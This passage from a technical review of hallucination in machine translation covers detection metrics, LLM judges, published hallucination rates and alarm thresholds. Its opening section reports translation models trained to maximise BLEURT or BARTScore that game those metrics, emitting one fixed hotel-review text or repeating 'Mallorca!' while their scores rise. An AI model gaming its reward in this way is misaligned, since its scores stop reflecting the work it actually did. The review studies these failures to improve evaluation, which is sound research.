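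One of those metrics, BLEURT, compares a translation with the reference. For English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system had learned to translate many different sources into nearly the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. The text contains the non-word *hilfehilfsbereit*, roughly "helphelpful". Its two most frequent versions appeared 689 and 386 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences.

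Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT rates it highly against almost any reference. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Training a German-English system to maximize another metric, BARTScore, led it to output "Mallorca!" over and over. The first failure closely resembles a fully detached hallucination and the second an oscillatory one, but the metrics had rewarded both during training.

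Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the translation data, which contain many hotel reviews. Such reviews may also explain why hotel staff appear so often in the hallucinations of Guerreiro and colleagues' system. For BARTScore, Yan and colleagues suspect the scoring method, which uses a language model's probabilities to judge quality. Repeated words are easy to predict, so they can score well. Log-probability has much the same weakness with loops.

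Training against COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but the model did not collapse into producing a single text. Yan and colleagues concluded that COMET might be more robust. They also found that training was safer with word-level constraints, added either by keeping the ordinary training objective alongside the metric or by combining several metrics.

COMET also has universal translations. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for one fixed text that would score well whatever the source. Their text scored 79.1 out of 100 on English to Japanese and 67.8 on English to German, both higher than the scores of M2M100, a general translation model that translated each sentence individually. The method also worked from Japanese and German into English.

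An ordinary translation system is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so this is mainly a danger for competitions and for systems trained to maximize a metric. A system trained to maximize COMET may hallucinate in ways that COMET scores highly, so a developer who trains with one metric should use a different method to look for failures.

Competition results show signs of this problem. Lavie and colleagues examined translation systems that had pushed up their metric scores, and compared metrics on all the systems and on a subset. COMET's agreement with human rankings was 0.709 on the full set and 0.770 on the subset. Agreement hardly changed for GEMBA-v2, which prompts an LLM for its scores, at 0.811 and 0.819.

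### Newer metrics and their use of the source

Metrics released since COMET-QE rely more on the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations in 14 directions and replaced each source with an unrelated sentence, leaving the translation and reference unchanged. In another test, they replaced only the reference.

| Metric | Original | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
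|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 hybrid, smaller version (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

When the source is unrelated, the translation is in effect fully detached, but COMET still scores it 0.84 because it agrees with the reference. This can happen in practice when a web-crawled test set contains mismatched pairs and a system has learned to reproduce them. XCOMET, a later metric in the COMET family that also marks individual errors, is about ten times as sensitive to the change of source.

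Gain and colleagues argue that the source should carry more weight than the reference, since a translation should be faithful to its source and a reference is only one possible rendering. On average, none of the three metrics meets this standard, though MetricX weighted the two about equally for translation out of English. The argument is sound for judging faithfulness, but for detection, a metric's sensitivity to the source matters more than the relative weight of source and reference, and the newer metrics are much better in this respect. The test always supplied a reference, so it doesn't show how the metrics behave without one.

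In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built the MetricX-25 metric on Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model that covers over 140 languages, instead of mT5. They kept the artificial failures in the training data. The input now names the source and target languages, and the dialect where relevant, to help the metric recognise when untranslated text is acceptable. Every example in the second training stage includes the source, because the MQM raters worked from the source without a reference.

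On ratings from 2024, the reference-free version ranked 54.8% of pairs of English-German translations the same way people did, compared with 52.6% for its predecessor. For Japanese to Chinese, the figure rose from 53.0% to 56.7%. Hallucinations are rare in the ordinary translations tested, so these gains provide little evidence about detection.

Results from the WMT25 evaluation task were less encouraging. Its organisers wanted evaluators that could handle the problems of LLM translators, such as wordy output and output in the wrong language. Several research teams contributed sets of deliberately difficult cases, which, according to Lavie and colleagues, showed that current evaluators were still susceptible to fluent but irrelevant content and unstable on very poor or unusual output. The problem evidently persisted in the field as a whole, despite MetricX-24's near-perfect ranking of artificial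 pairs.

### Language models as judges

An LLM can rate a translation without special training, given a prompt that contains the source and the translation. A developer can change the rating criteria by rewriting the prompt, for example to specify which language the customer ordered or to count a refusal as a failure. CometKiwi has no comparable way to use such information.

The WMT25 organisers gave 12 LLMs the same prompt, modelled on the ESA ratings, with no examples or fine-tuning. Other teams built more elaborate judges. One asked Gemma 3 27B for seven scores from 0 to 10, on aspects such as accuracy and fluency, and then for an overall score out of 100. TASER used OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

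The table compares some of these judges with metrics on the 14 language pairs that had references. The first column shows how well each one ranks whole translation systems, and the second shows how well it orders different translations of the same source, allowing for ties.

| Evaluator | Ranking systems | Ordering single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
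| TASER, no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.269 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The strongest LLMs were the best at ranking systems, where errors on individual translations average out. They were weaker at judging single translations, which is what a detector has to do, and even chrF did better than all of them at this. The result surprised the organisers. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, which may partly explain it.

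A judge with a low score in the second column may still detect hallucinations well. For example, a judge that gives 90 to each of ten decent translations and 5 to a hallucination would rank the decent ones poorly, but it would catch the hallucination with no false alarms. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested here.

A reference raised TASER's score on single translations from 0.499 to 0.549. Gain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which references consistently improved LLM judges, while the source sometimes did not help or even made them worse. That is a worrying sign for hallucination detection, where the judge can compare the translation only with the source.

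UvA-MT adjusted Gemma 3 12B so that the average probability it gives to a translation's tokens would track quality more closely, and used that probability as the score. This score is similar to sequence log-probability, an older measure, and had the lowest overall agreement of the main entries in the comparison, at 0.465.

Judges that mark where errors occur would be more useful to a reviewer, but they are still far from reliable. In the WMT25 task on error spans, Lavie and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall, over the characters each evaluator marked. The best system, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5%, and XCOMET reached 12% to 13%. A second human annotator, scored against the first, reached 47.5%.

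Much of that task involves small errors that people also disagree about. The Egyptian Arabic results are more relevant here because many of the translations were in the wrong dialect and the annotators marked them in full. In the Egyptian Arabic data, the second annotator found 76% of the marked text, while the larger XCOMET model found 18%. A system trained to mark individual mistakes can therefore have trouble detecting failures that affect a whole translation.

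Benkirane and colleagues tested LLM judges directly on hallucinations, using HalOmi. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesses. It is computed from the numbers of correct alarms (TP), false alarms (FP), missed hallucinations (FN) and sound translations left unflagged (TN):

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

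The detector that flagged 30 of 1,000 translations and caught 9 of the 10 hallucinations had a ROC AUC of 0.93, but its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.51 because 21 of the 30 flagged translations were false alarms. The coefficient also works for a judge that answers only yes or no.

Meta's Llama 3 70B exceeded the previous best method by as much as 0.16 in high-resource languages. The gains were smaller in low-resource languages, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was the strongest LLM on average. No single judge was best for every language, so a developer would need to test several on the relevant languages.

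*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* tested LLM judges on the HalluciGen data. The results depended heavily on the choice of LLM but little on the wording of the prompt. Entailment classifiers, which are far smaller, did about as well. They also did well on the German-English collection, so they are a reasonable alternative to an LLM judge for languages their training covers.

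## How often large translation models hallucinate

A detector's precision depends heavily on how often the translation system hallucinates, and published rates range from about 0.02% to 60%.

### Altered sentences

Guerreiro and colleagues carried out the broadest study in 2023. They tested M2M-100, Meta's family of encoder-decoder models that translate directly between 100 languages, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used small models for one language pair. The three versions of M2M-100 have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and all were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs. The study also covered SMaLL100, a model with 330 million parameters that learned from the largest version by distillation. Its developers used only 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair, so that languages with a lot of data would not dominate.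 The other two models were LLMs from OpenAI, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4.

In one experiment, the models translated English sentences into 31 languages before and after a small change: a misspelling, a capitalisation error or a common word inserted at the front. The team scored the translations with spBLEU, a version of BLEU suited to many languages. They kept only sentences for which every model scored above 9 before the change and the average score was in the top fifth. An output counted as a hallucination if the model's score fell below 3 after the change.

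An early version of the study by Guerreiro and colleagues, which did not include GPT-4, gives these average rates. Low-resource languages have little translated text for models to learn from.

| Model | Low-resource (7 languages) | Medium-resource (19) | High-resource (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
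| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

All these rates are low, partly because the test used only sentences that every model had translated fairly well. That rule removes the sentences most likely to cause hallucinations, especially in low-resource languages, where the weakest model determines which sentences remain. It may also help explain why ChatGPT hallucinated less often in low-resource languages than in medium-resource ones. The counts are small too. With about 1,200 damaged sentences per language, ChatGPT's rates correspond to about 5 hallucinations in the low-resource languages and 42 in the medium-resource ones. In the final version of the study, GPT-4 hallucinated less than the other models in low-resource languages.

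The quality of the original translation hardly predicted which sentences would fail after the change, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.01. ChatGPT never produced the character loops common in the M2M models' output. Nearly all the LLM hallucinations disappeared when the team sampled more translations of the same sentence, so many of them may have been due to chance rather than the model being unable to translate the sentence.

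### Ordinary text

Tests on damaged sentences measure how fragile a model is. To measure how often models fail in normal use, Guerreiro and colleagues had the M2M models and SMaLL100 translate clean Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in 64 translation directions. They flagged a translation if its source contribution (ALTI+) was extremely low or if it met the rule for repeated four-word sequences. They did not count a repetitive translation if its spBLEU score was above 9.

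The table gives average rates, with the median across translation directions in brackets for the low-resource group. The last two columns cover languages of all three resource levels.

| Model | Low-resource (16 directions) | Medium-resource (38) | High-resource (10) | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.055% | 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.254% | 0.025% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
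| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.110% | 0.010% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.034% | 0% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

All three M2M models had average hallucination rates above 10% in the low-resource directions, mostly because of a few very bad directions. The largest model's median was 2.2%, so the worse half of its low-resource directions must have averaged at least 20%. In high-resource languages, SMaLL100's rate of 0.005% represents one hallucination in about 20,000 translations, with about 2,000 sentences per direction. The largest model had none, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%.

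Results were similar for 25 directions that did not involve English. The average hallucination rates in low-resource directions were 12.6%, 12.2% and 6.6% for the M2M models in order of size, and 2.2% for SMaLL100. In directions with little or no training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, the model with 1.2 billion parameters hallucinated on nearly half the sentences. On separate test sets from the WMT competitions, Guerreiro and colleagues found that the largest model hallucinated at a rate of 9.4% in two low-resource directions and 0.12% in 20 medium-resource ones.

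Detached hallucinations were more common in low-resource languages than in other languages, where most hallucinations were oscillatory. Over 90% of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred in translations out of English.

### Model size

Guerreiro and colleagues found that larger M2M models hallucinated less when translating out of English but more, on average, when translating into it, where the rate rose with size from 1.8% to 2.3% to 2.5%. Their conclusion that larger models consistently hallucinate less is true of their averages for each resource level, which combine both directions.

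Medium- and high-resource languages contribute very little to these averages, so the increase must come from the eight low-resource languages. For those, the published figures imply that the hallucination rate into English rose from between 5.8% and 7.0% for the smallest model to almost 10% for the largest. The rate out of English fell from about 24% to 13% over the same range of sizes, so averaging the two directions hides the increase. A single language could account for the whole increase if its rate rose by 23 percentage points. Still, a developer who translates from a low-resource language into English can't assume from this study that a bigger model of the same family hallucinates less.

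SMaLL100 is the smallest of the four models and had by far the lowest hallucination rates in low-resource languages. Its training data were more evenly spread across languages. Like the M2M models, it has a 12-layer encoder, but its decoder has only 3 layers instead of 12. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weak decoder has to rely more on the encoder, and SMaLL100's higher source contribution fits this explanation. They didn't train versions that differed only in the decoder, so the balanced data may explain much of the difference.

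Fewer hallucinations did not necessarily mean better translations, since a model can take its content from the source and still translate it badly. In low-resource languages, the M2M models' hallucination rates correlated strongly with COMET scores (−0.80 to −0.85), but for SMaLL100 the correlation was only −0.39.

### Medical text and toxic output

Wang and Sennrich found a hallucination rate of at least 33% when a small medical model translated unfamiliar kinds of text. To see whether large models have the same weakness, Guerreiro and colleagues compared hallucination rates on Wikipedia text and TICO-19, a collection of COVID-19 material, in 18 translation directions. In low-resource languages, the medical text caused fewer hallucinations. The smallest M2M model's rates were 6.3% on medical text and 7.8% on Wikipedia, and the largest model's were 0.6% and 1.0%. In medium-resource languages,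 three of the four models did worse on medical text, but the largest difference was about 0.1 percentage points.

This is probably because the models were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, which cover many subjects, so medical text was less unfamiliar to them than the Koran was to a model trained on medicine leaflets. Hospital notes full of abbreviations might be a harder test than pandemic news and research papers.

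The team searched the hallucinations for words on published lists of toxic terms and found such words mainly in translations from English into low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic text. The same toxic phrases appeared in translations of many different source texts and in the output of several models. Larger models did not reliably produce fewer of them.

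This pattern suggested that the models had learned the phrases from their training data, and the team found reference translations there that matched the toxic hallucinations exactly. SMaLL100 also reproduced some of its teacher's toxic output, so distillation can pass on these hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues had deliberately caused the same kind of copying by pairing one target with many sources. Here it happened unintentionally in a widely used model, and a user who asked for a harmless sentence in Tamil could receive an insult.

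### What the 2023 rates assume

There is no natural cutoff for how low the source contribution must be before a translation counts as a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore set their thresholds using high-resource WMT text, which the models translate well, so that only 0.02% of translations fell below them. They chose 0.02% because it agreed with hallucination rates in earlier work.

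If the true rate of detached hallucinations on that text was 0.1%, the threshold could catch at most a fifth of them, and if it was zero, every flagged translation was a false alarm. The method therefore can't establish how often the models produce detached output in high-resource languages, because it starts from an assumption about that rate. This is also why the team left the high-resource WMT directions out of their results.

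Comparisons between languages are more informative, but they assume that a sound translation has a similar source contribution in every direction, which is doubtful. The M2M models generally had lower source contributions when translating out of English, and Dale and colleagues later found on HalOmi that source contribution detected hallucinations very well from English to German but worse than guessing from English to Russian. A threshold that suits one direction may therefore flag sound translations in another. As a safeguard, the team discarded any flagged translation whose LaBSE or CometKiwi score was among the best 10% on the WMT text, but a correct translation that was flagged and had an average score would still have counted as a hallucination.

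The difference between 0.03% and 11% is probably too large for such false alarms to explain, and the close relationship with COMET scores also suggests that the difference is real. The ranking of languages is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The figures for ordinary text exclude ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the internal values needed to compute source contribution, and the team did not want to mix detectors. The study therefore has no LLM rate to compare with the largest M2M model's 11.2%. ChatGPT's rates of 0.06% and 0.18% were measured on damaged versions of easy sentences, under a different definition of hallucination.

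### An LLM trained for translation

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) compares ALMA-7B-R, a translation LLM built on Llama 2, with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, an encoder-decoder model, on the same ordinary text. The researchers used each model to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLASER 2.0-QE score was 2.5 or lower out of 5.

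| Model | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B-R | 179 | 39 | 388 | 196 | 2,192 | 0.127% |
| NLLB-3.3B | 471 | 732 | 1,459 | 252 | 38,302 | 1.743% |

On average, NLLB hallucinated nearly 14 times as often as the LLM. But Chinese accounted for 93% of NLLB's hallucinations, and without Chinese the ratio drops to less than 4. The LLM hallucinated less often in every language, though in Russian the difference was small.

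Raising the BLASER threshold from 2.5 to 3 increased ALMA's measured hallucination rate from 0.127% to 1.07% on the same translations. Native speakers had checked translations flagged at 2.5 and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones, so few were false alarms. Nobody counted the hallucinations that scored above 2.5, so 0.127% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The 1.07% figure probably includes many ordinary bad translations.

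A sentence that caused a hallucination in one language rarely did so in another. In a second set of half a million sentences, 2,178 caused hallucinations in Chinese, and at most 17 of those did so in any other language. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals seemed to raise the risk, but which of these mattered depended on the language. For German, none had a statistically significant effect.

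The researchers then trained ALMA to prefer good translations over its own hallucinations, which reduced the average rate to 0.005%. At the looser threshold, the improvement was smaller, from 1.07% to 0.27%. BLASER also selected the training examples, so some of the improvement may be limited to failures that BLASER detects. Even so, modest further training can change the rate for this kind of model by more than a factor of ten, so a reported rate can quickly go out of date.

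### The 33% to 58% in HalloMTBench

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported far higher rates for leading LLMs after testing 17 models on HalloMTBench, their collection of translations from English into 11 languages. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Most of the others were below 58%, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, reached 84.0%. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board".

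The test contains only sentences on which an LLM had already failed, so its results don't mean that these models hallucinate on every third sentence they translate. For each language, Wu and colleagues drew 150,000 sentences from WMT24 material and 220,000 from HPLT, a collection of web text, for a total of 4.07 million across all languages. They kept only the source sentences of the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.

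Suppose that four models each translate a million sentences and each hallucinate on a different 300, a rate of 0.03%. If a researcher collects those 1,200 sentences and runs the same models on them again, each model fails on its own 300, a rate of 25%. If the models share some weaknesses, the rate is higher. A result of 33% is therefore roughly what this kind of selection would produce even if the models rarely hallucinate on ordinary text.

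The original 16 million translations by four commercial LLMs provide a better estimate of prevalence. The linguists confirmed hallucinations in about 0.03% of them, or one in 3,000. This is a minimum, because they reviewed only translations that the LLM judges had flagged. In the full data, Wu and colleagues found the highest rate, about 0.24%, for source texts of fewer than 50 characters. The rate was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. They suggest that short texts provide too little context and that models lose track of long ones.

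Some of the difficulty may come from the test rather than the models, since a judge can mistake a correct Japanese translation of a heading such as "Small arms" for Chinese. The most frequent confusions were between Japanese and Chinese and between Portuguese and other Romance languages.

The ranking is also less certain than the precise scores make it seem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came second and third, were two of the three judges, so they helped to judge their own translations. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of the hallucinations, depending on the type, but Wu and colleagues measured this only on examples that the same judges had already flagged. The agreement rates therefore do not show how many hallucinations the judges miss.

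The languages with the most hallucinations in HalloMTBench differ from those in the study of ALMA. Chinese had the fewest in HalloMTBench but was by far ALMA's worst language. A developer can't assume that one model will handle a language well just because another does.

### Small general-purpose LLMs

Some LLMs hallucinate often even on text not selected for difficulty. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-2B on about 900 WMT sentences per language. Its hallucination rate was 19.2% for Chinese, 29.5% for Russian, 30.8% for Japanese and 42.5% for Arabic. Other models' rates for Chinese were 32.2% (Llama, 1 billion parameters), 12.5% (Gemma, 9 billion) and 10.0% (Llama, 8 billion).

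These rates are about a hundred times ALMA's average, although ALMA is no larger than the bigger models here. Part of the difference comes from Wu and colleagues' broad definition of hallucination, which includes refusals and output in the wrong language. Their LLM judge may also count a seriously mistranslated phrase as a hallucination, whereas BLASER would rate it well above 2.5.

Training explains another part. Further training on 50,000 selected sentence pairs cut Llama's rate from 10.0% to 0.1%. That is very little data to learn Chinese from, so the model could probably translate most of the sentences already but had failed to carry out the task properly. By this broad definition, people who use a small downloaded chat model to translate should expect rates closer to 10% to 40% than to the 0.1% of a specialised model.

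### Dinka, Kanuri and other low-resource languages

Tests of newer models confirm that low-resource languages still pose most of the danger. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, used TICO-19 to assess whether aid workers could rely on commercial systems in an epidemic. In May and June 2026, they tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, on English and 36 other languages.

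For high-resource languages, every system produced usable translations. Results were worst for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. LLMs often invented the content when translating these languages into English. One Kanuri sentence means that any extension of surveillance would need an expiry date, but GPT-5.4 wrote that "the people have ten fingers and ten toes" and that someone counts them all together. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap as an instruction to kill people, and another as a statement that the World Health Organization had not approved masks against COVID-19.

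The models hallucinated most on the conversational part of the collection, which contains sentences that a doctor or patient might say. In many cases, they invented the output for all of it. The 2023 comparison of medical and Wikipedia text showed no sign of this, but it covered only nine languages, which did not include Dinka or Kanuri.

Bansal and colleagues had people rate some of the translations but did not count the hallucinations. Four raters compared the same 42 Gemini translations from Dinka with the English references. Each rater gave the lowest grade, for critical errors or incomprehensible text, to between 38% and 60% of the translations. For Hindi, the range was 0% to 2.4%. The figure was 7.1% for Lingala and 6.6% for Eritrean Tigrinya, each based on 168 Gemini translations. The lowest grade also covers misleading mistranslations and insults, so some of these outputs were not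 hallucinations.

GPT-5.4 probably did worse than Gemini on Dinka. Even excluding the sentences for which the user received nothing, its BLEU score was 9.4, compared with Gemini's 11.5. Google's dedicated translation service scored highest on both languages, with 14.3 on Dinka and 24.5 on Kanuri, but Bansal and colleagues considered even these translations too poor to use in a crisis.

Content filters also blocked some translations by OpenAI's models. In a collection of public health information, they stopped 28% of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka and 27% of those from Lingala. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters had wrongly blocked harmless translations or the model had invented something hateful. They saw no such blocking with Claude or Gemini. Earlier rates of empty responses were much lower, such as 0.55% for GPT-3.5 in *MultiSlav*, which covered Slavic languages.

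GPT-5.4 and Gemini also failed completely at translating into Kurmanji Kurdish. Both wrote Sorani Kurdish instead, which uses a different script. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji.

### Comparing the figures

| Study | System | Input | What counts | Detector | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | M2M, 12 billion | Wikipedia, high-resource directions | Detached or oscillatory output | Source contribution and n-gram rule | 0% |
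| Guerreiro and colleagues | M2M, 12 billion | Wikipedia, low-resource directions | Detached or oscillatory output | Source contribution and n-gram rule | 11.2% |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | ChatGPT | Damaged sentences, medium-resource languages | Collapse in quality after a small change | spBLEU | 0.18% |
| *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* | ALMA-7B-R | English news into five languages | Meaning far from the source | BLASER, strict or loose threshold | 0.13% or 1.07% |
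| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Four commercial LLMs | 4.07 million news and web sentences | Wrong language, untranslated text, additions, repetition | Three LLM judges, then linguists | 0.03% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 17 LLMs | Sentences on which those four LLMs had failed | The same | Three LLM judges | 33% to 58%, one at 84% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary WMT sentences into four languages | Any unfaithful output, wrong language or refusal | One LLM judge | 19% to 42% |
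| Bansal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Dinka health text into English | Critical errors | Four human raters | 38% to 60% |

Guerreiro and colleagues took the 0.02% rate from earlier work and assumed it when setting their thresholds; they did not measure it themselves. It is close to the 0.03% that linguists confirmed in the output of four commercial LLMs, so it is a reasonable figure for strong models and languages with plenty of data.

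Each of the other influences can change a rate by a factor of eight or more. ALMA's rate rises eightfold for the same translations with the looser BLASER threshold. The largest M2M model goes from no detected hallucinations to a rate of 11.2% when the languages change. Choosing only difficult sentences raises a rate from about 0.03% to above 30%. The definition can matter even more. When GPT-5.4 wrote Sorani instead of Kurmanji, every output was a hallucination under the definitions of Wu and colleagues, but under the 2022 taxonomy an accurate sentence in Sorani would not count as one.

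None of these studies measured how often a leading LLM produces fully or strongly detached translations of ordinary text across a wide range of low-resource languages. For now, someone translating English news into German with a strong model can reasonably expect fewer than one hallucination in a thousand sentences, while an aid worker using an LLM to read messages in Dinka should expect about half of the translations to be dangerously wrong or incomprehensible.

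## Choosing an alarm threshold and replacing flagged translations

A detector scores each translation, and the alarm threshold determines which translations it flags. A good threshold depends on how rare hallucinations are in the system's output and on what the service does with flagged translations.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

Suppose a system produces a million translations and hallucinates on 0.02% of them, a reasonable rate for a strong model and languages with plenty of data. That makes 200 hallucinations and 999,800 other translations. A detector with 90% recall catches 180 of the hallucinations. If it also flags 1% of the other translations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is only 1.8%. For a hallucination rate $h$, a recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$:

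$$\text{precision} = \frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could raise only 180 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.018%. The rate can be much higher for a language the system translates badly. If 10% of the translations were hallucinations, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 91%.

Precision on an annotated test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in everyday use. On the German-English collection, where Dale and colleagues counted 9.5% of the translations as hallucinations, LaBSE had a precision of 25.9% and a false-alarm rate of 26.9%. At that false-alarm rate and a hallucination rate of 0.02%, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. The real figure should be better, because LaBSE should flag a much smaller share of ordinary translations than of the preselected suspicious ones in the test set. But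 the size of that difference can't be calculated from the test set, so a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary output.

People can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by labelling only the translations it flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg had native speakers check the alarms that BLASER raised on about half a million ALMA translations per language. Of the 47 German alarms, 87% were right and about 6 were false, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% of the output. For Chinese, 97% of 2,178 alarms were right, and the false-alarm rate was about 0.014%.

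Both rates are below 0.018%, so precise alarms on ordinary text are possible. The recall is unknown, however, because nobody read the unflagged translations.

### Setting the threshold

For developers without labels, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend scoring translations of clean text from a domain that the model handles well, and setting the threshold at a low percentile of those scores. In 2022 they used roughly the 0.4th percentile of their 1.3 million held-out translations. A sample of only 10,000, where that percentile is the score of the 40th-worst translation, gave very similar thresholds.

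If nearly all the trusted output is sound, the false-alarm rate on similar text is close to the chosen percentile. A threshold at the 0.4th percentile flags about 4,000 of every million translations, so at a hallucination rate of 0.02%, at most 5% of the alarms could be right. A precision of 50% would require a threshold near the 0.02nd percentile, which Guerreiro and colleagues used in 2023. In a sample of 10,000 translations, the 0.02nd percentile is the second-worst score, and one odd sentence could shift it a lot. Setting a strict threshold therefore requires hundreds of thousands of trusted translations.

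In the 2023 study, each model had its own threshold for source contribution. Languages may need their own thresholds too. When Tang, Chatterjee and Garg raised the BLASER threshold from 2.5 to 3, the number of alarms rose about fourfold for Russian and fivefold for German, but nearly thirteenfold for Icelandic.

The percentile method is least useful for languages into which the model often hallucinates. If 10% of a model's translations into some language are hallucinations, flagging the worst-scoring 0.4% can catch at most 4% of them. The developer would have to use a threshold from a language with better output, although the two languages' scores may not be comparable.

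With labelled examples, a developer can choose the threshold directly. The quality estimator that Vasileva and Sim adapted rates translations from 0 to 2 and then sorts them into quality categories. Its developers chose the boundaries that gave the highest F-score on a development set, and the threshold was reset after the training on overgenerations. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the F-score is

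$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because precision depends on the hallucination rate, so does the best threshold. Here are two hypothetical thresholds for the same detector:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F-score if half the examples are hallucinations | F-score if 0.02% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.57 |

A developer who calibrated on the balanced set would choose the loose threshold, and almost every alarm in everyday use would be false.

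False alarms may still be acceptable if they take little work to handle and do little harm. In the example with 1.8% precision, human reviewers spending one minute per alarm would need about 170 hours to find the 180 hallucinations. If the system instead produced ten new translations for each flagged source, it would do about 10% more translating in total, and a false alarm would do no harm as long as the replacement was as good as the original. The threshold can therefore be looser for automatic replacement than for alarms that go to people or block a translation.

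### DeHallucinator

Guerreiro and colleagues built an automatic replacement method in 2022 and called it DeHallucinator. It has three steps:

1. The detector flags translations with a low sequence log-probability.
2. The model translates each flagged source ten more times with dropout on, so that the outputs vary.
3. COMET-QE scores the alternatives, and the one with the highest score replaces the original.

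They tested it on 200 flagged translations chosen at random from their German-English collection and had people annotate the replacements. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its original level. Almost all the correct translations stayed correct, and most of those with lesser errors became correct.

In one of the hallucinations, the system had turned the remark about mobile phones into a sentence about friendly staff. The replacement was about phones that can do "everything except on laundry and dustproofing". The English is clumsy, and "dustproofing" should be "vacuuming", but the reader at least learns what the source is about. For the sentence about the two-person van, the replacement dropped the staff and the clean room and correctly stated that "there was enough room for us both".

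Besides their link with the training data, COMET-QE's habit of overlooking fully detached hallucinations may help explain why these were the hardest to replace.

### Why a poor detector can choose well

COMET-QE worked here even though it had missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations in the same collection. In DeHallucinator, it only has to rank translations of the same source, which is easier than judging translations of different sources against one threshold.

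The choice is also easier because most hallucinations are unstable. Suppose two of the ten alternatives for a flagged sentence are hallucinations. Picking one at random would give a sound translation, or at least a lesser error, 80% of the time, and even a weak metric should improve on that. If all ten are hallucinations, no metric can help. A service could run the detector again on the chosen translation and withhold it if the detector still flags it.

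Other scores can also be used to select the replacement, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having new candidates. Guerreiro and colleagues got slightly worse results with log-probability than with COMET-QE. Dale and colleagues later found that selecting by source contribution (ALTI+) worked about as well as selecting by COMET-QE. A developer with access to the translation model can therefore detect and replace hallucinations without running a second network.

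### Falling back on another system

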